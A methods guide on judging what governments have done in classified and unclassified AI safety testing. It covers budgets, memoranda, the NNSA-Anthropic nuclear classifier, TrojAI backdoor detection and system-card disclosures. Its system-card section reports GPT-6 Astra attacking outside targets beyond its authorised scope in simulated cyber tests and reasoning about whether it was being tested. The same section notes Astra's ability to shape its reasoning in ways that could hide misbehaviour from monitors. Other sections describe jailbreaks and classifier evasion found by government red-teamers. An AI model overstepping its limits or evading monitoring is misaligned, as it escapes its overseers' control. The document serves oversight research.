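| Research solicitations | SAM.gov, IARPA and DARPA sites | Ordered | The agency may never fund a project |
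| Contract awards | USAspending.gov, Find a Tender | Funded | The headline sum may be a ceiling, and classified contracts are missing |
| Job advertisements | USAJOBS, Civil Service Jobs, laboratories' own sites | Funded, at best | The post may stay empty |
| Laboratory technical reports | OSTI.gov, Defense Technical Information Center | Result known | The most sensitive findings may be in a separate classified report |
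| Audit reports | Government Accountability Office, inspectors general, National Audit Office | Carried out | The auditors may describe work that has since changed |
| Legislators' questions | Hearing transcripts, Hansard, members' letters | Carried out, sometimes with a partial result | The speaker may garble a briefing or repeat a news story |

These traces are often not independent. An agency may write a budget request and a job advertisement because of the same directive, and together they show only that it meant to test models. Evidence from someone who did or checked the work adds much more.

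The Pentagon's budget documents describe many of its research projects individually, but the US government publishes only totals for intelligence spending, and the British government publishes one combined figure for its intelligence agencies. The lack of a line for AI testing in either intelligence budget is therefore not evidence that the agencies do none.

Contract awards can also lead reviewers to overestimate spending on safety testing. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. A reviewer who counted the maximum total of $800 million as safety testing would add about 80 times the American centre's reported annual allocation, although the work may have included no safety tests.

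Legislators sometimes reveal classified work that has no other public record. At a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which NDTV published as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. According to the official, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in government computers. The model found some within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly.

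Both accounts are good evidence that the exercise took place, but they differ on the result. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so a reviewer should mark the exercise as carried out and give both versions of the result.

### Separating tests of military systems from safety research

The exercise Warner mentioned also doesn't belong in a count of AI safety tests, because the agencies were using Mythos to test their own computers.

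Armed forces and intelligence agencies test AI as they have long tested other equipment, checking that a system is accurate, reliable and secure enough for its job before they rely on it. Researchers who study the safety of general-purpose models investigate other questions, such as whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon or would act against its operator's instructions. Counting equipment tests as safety research can make a government look much more active in AI safety than it is.

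President Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) required agencies to judge for themselves whether a model they were considering was suitable for national-security use. It explicitly excluded this task from the civilian AI Safety Institute's responsibilities.

Several later projects sound like safety testing but have other purposes. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* describes a task force, spanning Cyber Command and the NSA, that will assess how to deploy commercial models safely on highly classified networks. It will need to test the models, but mainly to find out whether the government can use them. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the US nuclear weapons agency announced its first cloud system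 cleared for secret nuclear data. Officials could run classified model tests on it, but the agency said its purpose was to support an AI-for-science programme.

Other work is harder to classify, such as Mjölnir, a platform that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, helped the Department of Energy build. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, power companies and others can upload a model, attack it, and measure how easily an attacker could manipulate it or extract information. The platform is for the energy sector, but the attacks could reveal weaknesses in general-purpose models too. The launch does not show which models anyone has tested on it.

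The NSA's AI unit, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, does both kinds of work. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines the unit's task as promoting the secure use of AI in national-security systems and the defence industry. But NSA (2026) announced in October that the unit had joined the American testing centre in writing the voluntary practices for AI incidents. Those practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of the harm in a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target in an ordinary cyber incident. AI agents acting without instruction are a central concern of AI safety research. A reviewer should therefore sort projects by research question rather than by agency, and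 keep a separate list of those whose purpose is unclear.

### Classified tests under two presidential memoranda

NSM-25 is the most detailed public order for classified tests of general-purpose models. In it, Biden gave the civilian institute the lead on voluntary, unclassified tests before release, except for nuclear risks, and told security agencies to build classified tests alongside them. The NSA had 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to develop rapid tests of whether a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, had the same deadline but only had to "seek to develop" tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

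For the nuclear programme, the order required NNSA staff to build automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers and a secure way to bring companies' models into government facilities. By April 22, 2025, the department had to use these tools on a frontier model and finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving it. The staff were to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more of its abilities.

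By July 21, 2025, and every year after, the Energy Department had to send the president a report with a summary of its findings on each model, any recommended corrective action, and a judgement on whether its methods were adequate. Only the first report fell due before President Trump cancelled NSM-25 in early June 2026. That report is a good target for a freedom-of-information request, because the requester can name its author, subject and due date. Officials may well answer that it is classified or a privileged presidential communication, but even a refusal could confirm that they wrote it. Agencies also had to share test results with the civilian institute within 30 days, subject to classification rules, so NIST may hold related records.

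Biden also asked for a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake them for offensive weapons development. That concern gives agencies another reason to say little about such work, besides the risk of helping an attacker.

Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), officials called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The public part of the new memorandum has no order for nuclear, chemical or biological tests of models and no yearly report on them. It does include these instructions:

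- Within 90 days, officials must plan more computing power for national-security work, including an "AI test range" if money is available.
- Within 120 days, or by about the start of October 2026, the NSA's director, acting for the Secretary of War, and the Director of National Intelligence must submit standard methods for testing AI. Officials may then publish them "where appropriate".
- In the same period, agencies must form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and other threats. These may include joint red-teaming.

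Most of this concerns AI the government will use or technology it wants to protect. The test methods could still be informative if officials publish them, since the NSA might use similar techniques to judge dangerous capabilities. The memorandum also marks a shift away from civilian testers. According to the Wall Street Journal's June story, republished by the Hindustan Times, the memorandum's section on AI threats leaves out the American testing centre. Trump also didn't address the memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses the centre.

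The NNSA may have kept testing AI models for nuclear risks after June 2026. The new memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain new orders. The NNSA had also tested models before NSM-25 publicly ordered it to. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden signed NSM-25. The pilot then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

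Executive Order 14409, a public replacement order, provides for a classified NSA benchmark for cyber testing. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme. The article is therefore evidence of what the NSA wants to do, but it does not show what the agency has tested.

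Congress has also ordered testing through a law that a president can't simply rescind. A section of the 2026 defence authorisation act, summarised in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards and ensure there are secure environments for evaluating models. The section applies to publicly available models that the agencies run on classified systems, so it may produce more equipment tests than safety research.

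The public record shows that Biden ordered the cyber tests, but not that anyone carried them out. The work with Anthropic is public evidence that nuclear tests of general-purpose models were carried out, but there is no public evidence that the Energy Department met NSM-25's deadlines or sent the president its report.

### A classifier for nuclear queries

Outsiders can partly assess a later result of the NNSA's work with Anthropic. In August 2025 the company published *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, which describes a classifier, a program that tries to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

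The NNSA couldn't give Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so they had to build the classifier without sharing either. After about a year of red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran these through the classifier and sent back the results. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated the cycle.

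In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each type it used, but the three results are enough to work out the mix. All the errors were misses, so misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the worrying ones:

share of prompts that were worrying = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

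FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the validation used more than 300 artificial prompts. If this test used 300, only about 81 of them were harmless. With no false alarms in 81 tries, a common statistical rule puts the upper end of the 95% confidence range at about 3 ÷ 81, or 3.7%. The result is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate as high as about 370 in every 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics. Even that limit assumes that the artificial prompts resembled real ones.

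Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic and found that it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly recognised them as news discussions. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know the company had switched it on. This test was more realistic than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic didn't say how many prompts it involved or how many the classifier missed.

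The warning signs, test prompts and red-teaming findings remain private. Readers know roughly how well a filter worked in 2025, but not whether any Claude model could have given useful help to someone building a nuclear weapon. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers may hold related results.

It's also unclear whether the partnership survived. In early 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use, and an NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. But work may have continued despite the directive. In April Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's newest model even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had designated the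 company a supply-chain risk.

The classifier counts as "result known", although the result comes from the company, not the NNSA. The red-teaming behind it counts only as "carried out".

### Open programmes at IARPA and DARPA

Intelligence and defence agencies also pay for AI research that anyone can read. Since 1985, US policy has generally left federally funded basic research unrestricted unless it is classified, so university teams working for IARPA or DARPA can usually publish.

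IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 to find trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training. A model with a trojan works normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, it might read road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Teams in the programme wrote software that estimated the probability that a model contained a trojan. NIST built collections of clean and tampered models, gave the teams some to practise on, and ran their software on models they hadn't seen. It put the scores on a public leaderboard and released many of the models. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models.

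Outsiders can inspect the method, compare the teams' scores and try their own detector on the same models, but they can't tell from this whether an intelligence agency has ever used such a detector on a model it planned to deploy.

DARPA's programme on deceptive inputs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, released software for testing models and their defences. Other DARPA programmes need checking before they are counted as AI safety evaluation. Because SABER, which started in 2025, aims to create a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems, much of its work is equipment testing. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. Finalists released their code, but the competition was not about the safety of the models.

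A reviewer can easily miss who paid for this work. The Army Research Office signed contracts for TrojAI on IARPA's behalf, so searching contract records for "IARPA" may find nothing. Searching papers' acknowledgements for the programme's name works better. TrojAI and the DARPA programme on deceptive inputs both reach "result known", so neither agency keeps all its AI research secret.

### British defence and intelligence work

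The Laboratory for AI Security Research is a partnership that the British minister Pat McFadden announced in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial government funding. Its partners include the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre (which is part of GCHQ), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. They study how AI affects national security, including how to protect AI systems from attack and how attackers might use them.

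The funding is a poor measure of how much testing takes place, because it has to cover several kinds of research and the partners could spend other budgets on similar work. Academics who receive the funding can publish papers, which reviewers can find by searching the acknowledgements. The announcement alone shows only that the laboratory was funded.

The National Cyber Security Centre publishes guidance and threat assessments. In May 2025 it judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient over the following two years. The centre's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so secret evidence may have shaped this judgement. But the assessments contain no scores for particular models, and the centre could have reached this judgement without testing any.

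British intelligence staff may have had the chance to run their own tests. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI. This access is not evidence of a separate evaluation, because they may have used the model to look for flaws in British systems or only read AISI's results.

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence, the defence laboratory's parent department, issued rules on "dependable" AI that require military teams to show their AI systems are safe and reliable enough for use. Documents on how to meet the rules may contain useful methods, but they mostly count as equipment testing.

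Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to GCHQ, and other public bodies can refuse to release information that came from it. The defence laboratory and AISI's parent department must answer requests, though they can claim exemptions for defence and national security. Requests about AI evaluation should therefore go to them first and ask about their own work.

In these British examples, the record shows only that dedicated government testing of general-purpose models outside AISI has been funded. Individual papers and assessments show more than funding on narrower questions, but they don't show that the cyber centre or the defence laboratory has completed a safety evaluation of a frontier model.

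### What is public about Chinese state testing

China's government requires a form of testing that has no close British or American equivalent. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. A technical document from February 2024 set a minimum of 2,000 test questions for companies to prepare, and a target of refusing at least 95% of a sample of questions that a service ought not to answer. The topics include discrimination, violations of privacy and political content that the authorities forbid.

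China's internet regulator publishes lists of registered services, so these reviews count as "carried out". Most of them don't correspond to Western tests for weapons or loss of control. The difference is easy to miss in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. A reviewer who counts every Chinese assessment translated as an "AI safety assessment" would include a lot of content control.

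In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. That work reaches "result known". It is closer to the work of a public research institute, such as the British one, than to a classified programme, and the laboratory's state backing doesn't mean that security agencies directed the tests.

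Very little public information in English addresses whether China's armed forces or intelligence services test general-purpose models for the same dangers. Chinese procurement notices, military journals and university theses are better places to look. A reviewer who hasn't searched them in Chinese should record the question as "unsearched" rather than "none found".

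## Using AI developers' reports as evidence of government tests

Outsiders know how well the nuclear classifier worked because Anthropic published the figures. Developers disclose other government tests, usually in system cards, the safety reports they issue with new models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes a finding by the American centre on the model's biological capabilities. By then, the centre had gone 16 months without publishing a report devoted to an American model.

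### Why a company can disclose what a government withholds

Information about an unreleased model belongs largely to its developer, so the developer can often publish a result that an agency has promised to keep confidential. Developers also learn at least some of the results. When the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST announced that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. However, a developer can't release classified material, and it may never see the test questions behind a finding.

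Those agreements had no terms for informing the public, so the companies could largely decide what to reveal. Knowing that a government has tested a model may reassure customers and regulators, even if the company doesn't disclose the results. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK institute, the US centre and METR among the organisations that have tested the company's models. The list is evidence that tests took place, but it doesn't show which models the organisations tested or what they found.

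### Recording what the cards contain

A reviewer can start with the 2025 and 2026 cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then add those from Microsoft, xAI and other developers. A full-text search should cover every name that a government tester has used, including the NNSA, as well as "government" and "national security". OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.5 card that the American centre worked with "U.S. Government partners" on the model, but doesn't name them. OpenAI also spread the card's four government tests across the sections on biology, cyber capabilities and cyber safeguards, so a reviewer who read only one section would miss some of them.

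For each test, the reviewer should record the model, the domain, the length of access, whether the testers had a version with reduced safeguards, whether the card gives a finding, and who wrote the summary. The version matters because companies sometimes release one model in two forms. For example, Anthropic issued a single card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners. A cybersecurity score for Mythos 5 is evidence of the model's underlying ability, but not of what a member of the public could get from Fable 5.

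The table applies this procedure to six releases from 2026. "Unsearched" means the entry is still open, not that the developer did not mention a government test.

| Model | Month | Government tests named | Government finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | US centre: biology | Test only |
| GPT-5.5 | April | US centre: biology and cyber; UK institute: cyber and safeguards | Yes, for all four |
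| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Unsearched | Unsearched |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | UK institute: cyber | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | UK institute: alignment and monitorability | Yes, for both |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Unsearched | Unsearched |

Three of the six entries in the table record a government finding, and one records only that testing took place. The Opus 4.6 entry relies on a heading in the contents list of Anthropic's card, "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI", under the results on biological risk. (ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's higher safety levels.) The heading and its placement show the tester and the domain, but not the result. The table includes no Google DeepMind card, so it can't support a comparison between companies.

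How much weight a summary of a government test deserves depends partly on who wrote it. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's July 24 *System Card* (2026) for that model, thezvi reports that AISI found the model's cyber performance broadly similar to that of Mythos 5, but modestly worse. The commentary quotes AISI in the first person ("We judge"). AISI's own words are better evidence of what it concluded than a company's paraphrase, although a company can still choose which passages to print.

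A comparison can also reveal a test of another model. AISI could hardly have ranked Opus 5 against Mythos 5 without cyber results for both, so the Opus 5 finding is evidence of a Mythos 5 test, even if the Mythos 5 card doesn't mention one. Similarly, the American centre compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5 in biology and with GPT-5.3-Codex in cyber. The centre may have tested the older models only as baselines, perhaps after their release, so a reviewer should record that these tests took place but not assume they were full pre-release evaluations.

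### What the GPT-5.5 card adds

The American centre received two versions of GPT-5.5, one close to the version OpenAI launched and one that refused fewer requests. It tested whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reports that the testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in such capabilities compared with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse.

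This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safe. The centre compared it with an older model, and OpenAI doesn't say how capable that model was in the same scenarios. The word "broad" also doesn't rule out an increase on some narrower task. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk.

OpenAI reports the centre's cyber finding just as briefly. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a test of finding software flaws, but experts who probed it by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI gives no scores for these results. By contrast, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the two governments' own report on an earlier model, links to a detailed technical report.

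Even so, the entries help identify some of the more than 40 evaluations in NIST's total. OpenAI issued the card 12 days before NIST announced that total, so the total very probably includes the tests of GPT-5.5.

OpenAI gives much more detail about the British tests. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% within five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 points, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, with a margin of 19.8 points. These figures are enough to work out how many tasks AISI used. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, they fit a set of 21 tasks:

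GPT-5.5: 19 ÷ 21 = 90.5%

GPT-5.4: 15 ÷ 21 = 71.4%

A set of 42 tasks could give the same percentages, but the margins would be smaller. The gap between the two models is therefore only four tasks, and AISI cautioned that GPT-5.5's lead over the other models AISI had tested was within the margin of error.

The least flattering finding is that AISI, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem. In the next subsection, OpenAI reports that its final safeguards blocked every verified severe jailbreak from "these campaigns". That phrase refers to separate tests by outside red-teamers, but a hurried reader could easily think it also covers AISI's attack.

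The card doesn't state how long either government had access. OpenAI did give dates for tests by SecureBio, a private non-profit, which ran from April 2 to 9. Without dates for the government tests, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring result came from weeks of testing or a few days.

### The September 2025 posts

Some of the most detailed accounts of government testing are in AI developers' blog posts. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the American centre and AISI. AISI and NIST directed readers to the posts, and NIST credited the centre's research with concrete security improvements. These links make it somewhat less likely that the posts contain invented or badly distorted claims, but they don't show that the posts were complete.

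The American centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The centre's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

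AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August, it repeatedly looked for weaknesses, reported them and tested again after OpenAI made changes. This work led to more than a dozen detailed reports, some about the filters that judge whether content is dangerous and others about gaps that let content bypass those filters. OpenAI retrained some filters, changed its products and corrected how it enforced its policies.

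Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of the company's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The government testers found ways to mislead the classifiers, disguise harmful requests and build attacks that worked across many subjects. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses and redesigned its defences after another discovery. It was still using a more recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards, and the post doesn't say it had fixed the underlying weakness.

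Anthropic let testers see the scores its classifiers gave, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors, so these results don't show how easily an ordinary attacker could have succeeded. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. But neither company gives success rates before and after the fixes for the full set of attacks, so readers can't measure the improvement.

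### Comparing the two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

Readers can compare a company's account with a government's when both publish on the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and AISI published its own report on the model's unsanctioned attacks on September 28.

The card describes simulations in which Astra faced a difficult cyber test and appeared to have been given internet access by accident. When AISI's instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that AISI didn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

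Both AISI and OpenAI disclosed the attacks. But AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models, while the card's summary of this test gives no figure for an earlier model. The overview at the start of the card doesn't mention the attacks. It describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope.

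OpenAI's claim relies on its own tests. In one simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra could behave better than Sol on those tasks and worse in AISI's. AISI may also have finished its comparison after September 3, so the missing figure doesn't prove that OpenAI left it out deliberately. But anyone who used only the card would not know that AISI had found an increase.

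The card also contains findings on monitorability, meaning how easily a second system can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. AISI asked Astra to follow rules about what its reasoning could contain. Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Astra could more easily hide incriminating thoughts. AISI didn't have time to finish its tests on longer tasks involving tools, so it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. Any summary of the result should mention these limits.

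### Statements about the US review

According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company went through the "standard testing process together with the government" for Astra and said the government didn't ask for any changes. He presumably meant the US government, but the quoted words don't show which agency did the testing or whether it used the classified cyber benchmark.

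Brockman's statement is good evidence that OpenAI took part, but it isn't a test result. The same applies to any executive's announcement that a company submitted a model for review. Officials might have requested no changes because they found the safeguards adequate, they saw the exercise as a way to gather information, or their tests missed something. The commentary's author suspects that the people running the tests don't understand what is going on. The absence of requested changes can't mean that Astra lacked dangerous abilities, since OpenAI itself had rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its framework.

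OpenAI may have changed what it discloses in its cards. In April, the GPT-5.5 card's sections on biological and cyber capabilities included findings from the American centre. In September, OpenAI named only private outside evaluators, SecureBio and Irregular, in the same sections of the Astra card. The new US review may have replaced the centre's tests or imposed stricter confidentiality. Or the centre may not have tested Astra in those fields, or OpenAI may have chosen not to report the results. Two cards aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

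### Do developers report only favourable tests?

Developers have a motive to report tests that make them look good. OpenAI has reported some unfavourable findings, such as the unverified safeguards for GPT-5.5 and Astra's simulated attacks. But these examples are little evidence of how many others it left out, because the public never sees a complete list of the tests.

Results can't always be clearly classed as favourable or unfavourable, either. A high cyber score is a warning about misuse, but it can also help sell a model to security companies. Findings about weak safeguards are better evidence of candour because they have little marketing value, apart from making the company look open.

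A reviewer can reduce the bias by checking the government's publications for comparisons and caveats that the company left out, and by comparing successive cards from the same developer. If a later card omits a tester or domain, the reviewer can ask both organisations whether the test took place and whether the tester approved the company's summary. A clear answer that no test took place would rule out a hidden one, though a refusal to answer wouldn't reveal the result.

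The reviewer should also find out whether the tester had access to the model. AISI didn't have access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, for example, so Anthropic had no pre-release AISI finding to publish or suppress.

Cards can change after publication, so dated copies are useful here too. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model will behave reliably in other settings.

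## Estimating how much is missing and what it might contain

Developers have disclosed some findings that governments withheld, but outsiders still know almost nothing about most of the American centre's 40-odd evaluations. A reviewer can't recover those results but can set bounds on what they might contain, decide how much weight an absence of reports deserves, and compare earlier secret research with the public research of its time.

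### Bounds on unpublished findings

Suppose a body has completed N evaluations and published n of them, and k of the published ones report a particular finding, such as weak safeguards. At one extreme, none of the unpublished evaluations had that finding, and at the other, all of them did. The share of all evaluations with the finding therefore lies between:

k ÷ N and (k + N − n) ÷ N

Suppose a government body completed 40 evaluations and published 8, of which 6 reported weak safeguards. The share of all 40 that found weak safeguards could be as low as 6 ÷ 40, or 15%, if none of the 32 unpublished evaluations found them, and as high as (6 + 32) ÷ 40, or 95%, if all of them did. The share among the published reports is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, but that figure describes the whole set only if the published evaluations were typical.

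The actual number of published US evaluations was five when NIST announced its total. To find k, a reviewer has to choose a finding and read all five reports to see which contain it. For weak safeguards, k is two. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The other report is NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found significant shortcomings in that report's safeguard results. The reports on o1, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro have no results on safeguards.

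| Assumption | Completed (N) | Published (n) | With finding (k) | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40 | 8 | 6 | 15% | 95% |
| All five US reports count | 40 | 5 | 2 | 5% | 92.5% |
| "More than 40" means 49 | 49 | 5 | 2 | 4% | 94% |
| Only tests under agreements with developers count | 40 | 2 | 1 | 2.5% | 97.5% |

The gap between the limits is always (N − n) ÷ N, or one minus the disclosure ratio. It is therefore wider if the total is more than 40 than if it is exactly 40, because outsiders don't know the result of any of the extra evaluations. The last row covers the possibility that NIST left its tests of Chinese models out of the total.

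The upper limit also depends on what the reviewer asks. It is 92.5% for the share of evaluations that *reported* weak safeguards, but 100% for the share of tested models that *had* them, because the three reports without safeguard results then count as unknowns too.

There is also some doubt about what to count. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on maths, reading comprehension and a set of questions in fourteen languages. According to NIST's published account, the institutes wanted to learn how to run tests jointly and weren't looking for new results. Counting this exercise would bring the number of published evaluations to six and lower the upper limit from 92.5% to 90%.

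These ranges are wide, but they hold however the body chose what to publish. Anyone who claims a narrower range is adding an assumption and should state it. For example, suppose a former official said credibly that between a fifth and three-fifths of the 35 unpublished evaluations found weak safeguards. The range would then shrink to 22.5% to 57.5% (from (2 + 7) ÷ 40 to (2 + 21) ÷ 40), but it would be only as reliable as the official's estimate.

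Developers' disclosures narrow the range without any such assumption, if the reviewer can match them to evaluations in the total. If a system card revealed the results of three more evaluations, two of which found weak safeguards, n would rise to 8 and k to 4, and the range would be 10% to 90%. These limits would be correct even if the developer had picked those three to look good.

### What silence shows

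A reviewer may not even know whether a programme exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a lack of publications should change the reviewer's mind. Let q be the probability, before any search, that the programme exists, and p the probability that a real programme would have produced something the reviewer could find. If there is no programme, there is nothing to find. The probability that the programme exists, after an unsuccessful search, is:

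q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

If 100 of 200 possible programmes are real, the starting probability that any one of them is real is 50%. If each real programme has a 5% chance of publishing, 95 of them will have no publications, and neither will the 100 that don't exist. A search that finds no publications therefore lowers the probability only slightly, to 49% (95 of 195). If the chance of publishing is 90%, only 10 real programmes will have no publications, and the same search lowers the probability to 9% (10 of 110).

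The estimate therefore depends on p, and a reviewer should be able to explain where that number came from. The law is a good place to start. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of science Peter Galison (2004) explains that under the US Atomic Energy Acts, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone writes it down, even if the writer has no clearance. So p is close to zero for detailed results on whether a model can help design such a weapon.

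The body's own publication record is another source, but only if someone has counted the completed work separately. NIST gave a total for the American centre's evaluations, so a reviewer can work out that the centre had published about one in eight by May 2026. Both of the centre's 2025 reports on Chinese models included censorship results, but outsiders can't tell whether it ran other censorship tests that it didn't publish.

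The centre finished its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days before release, and NIST published its Kimi K2 Thinking results 36 days after that model came out. If test results are going to be published at all, they will probably appear within a couple of months. Two weeks of silence is therefore weak evidence that none will be published, but the evidence is much stronger after a year.

p must also account for the reviewer's search. Suppose a programme has a 90% chance of publishing, but the search finds only 40% of what such bodies publish (the review's recall). Then p is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, and an unsuccessful search leaves the probability that the programme exists at 39% instead of 9%.

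The chance that a test is disclosed, p, is higher when the developer can disclose it as well as the agency. If the agency has a 5% chance of disclosing a test and the developer has a 40% chance, the chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Silence from both would then lower the probability that a test took place from 50% to 36%. This assumes that the agency and the developer decide independently, which they may not do if both have signed the same nondisclosure agreement. Developers may be unable to disclose results from the NSA's classified benchmark if Budd (2026) is right that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when developers see them.

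A halt order lowers p, the chance of publication, so silence after the order is weaker evidence that the work does not exist than silence before it. Suppose an order cut p from 90% to 10%. Given silence, the probability that the work existed would be 9% before the order and 47% after it. If the reviewer thinks there is only a 70% chance that the order is in force, p is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%, and the probability that the work exists is 40%.

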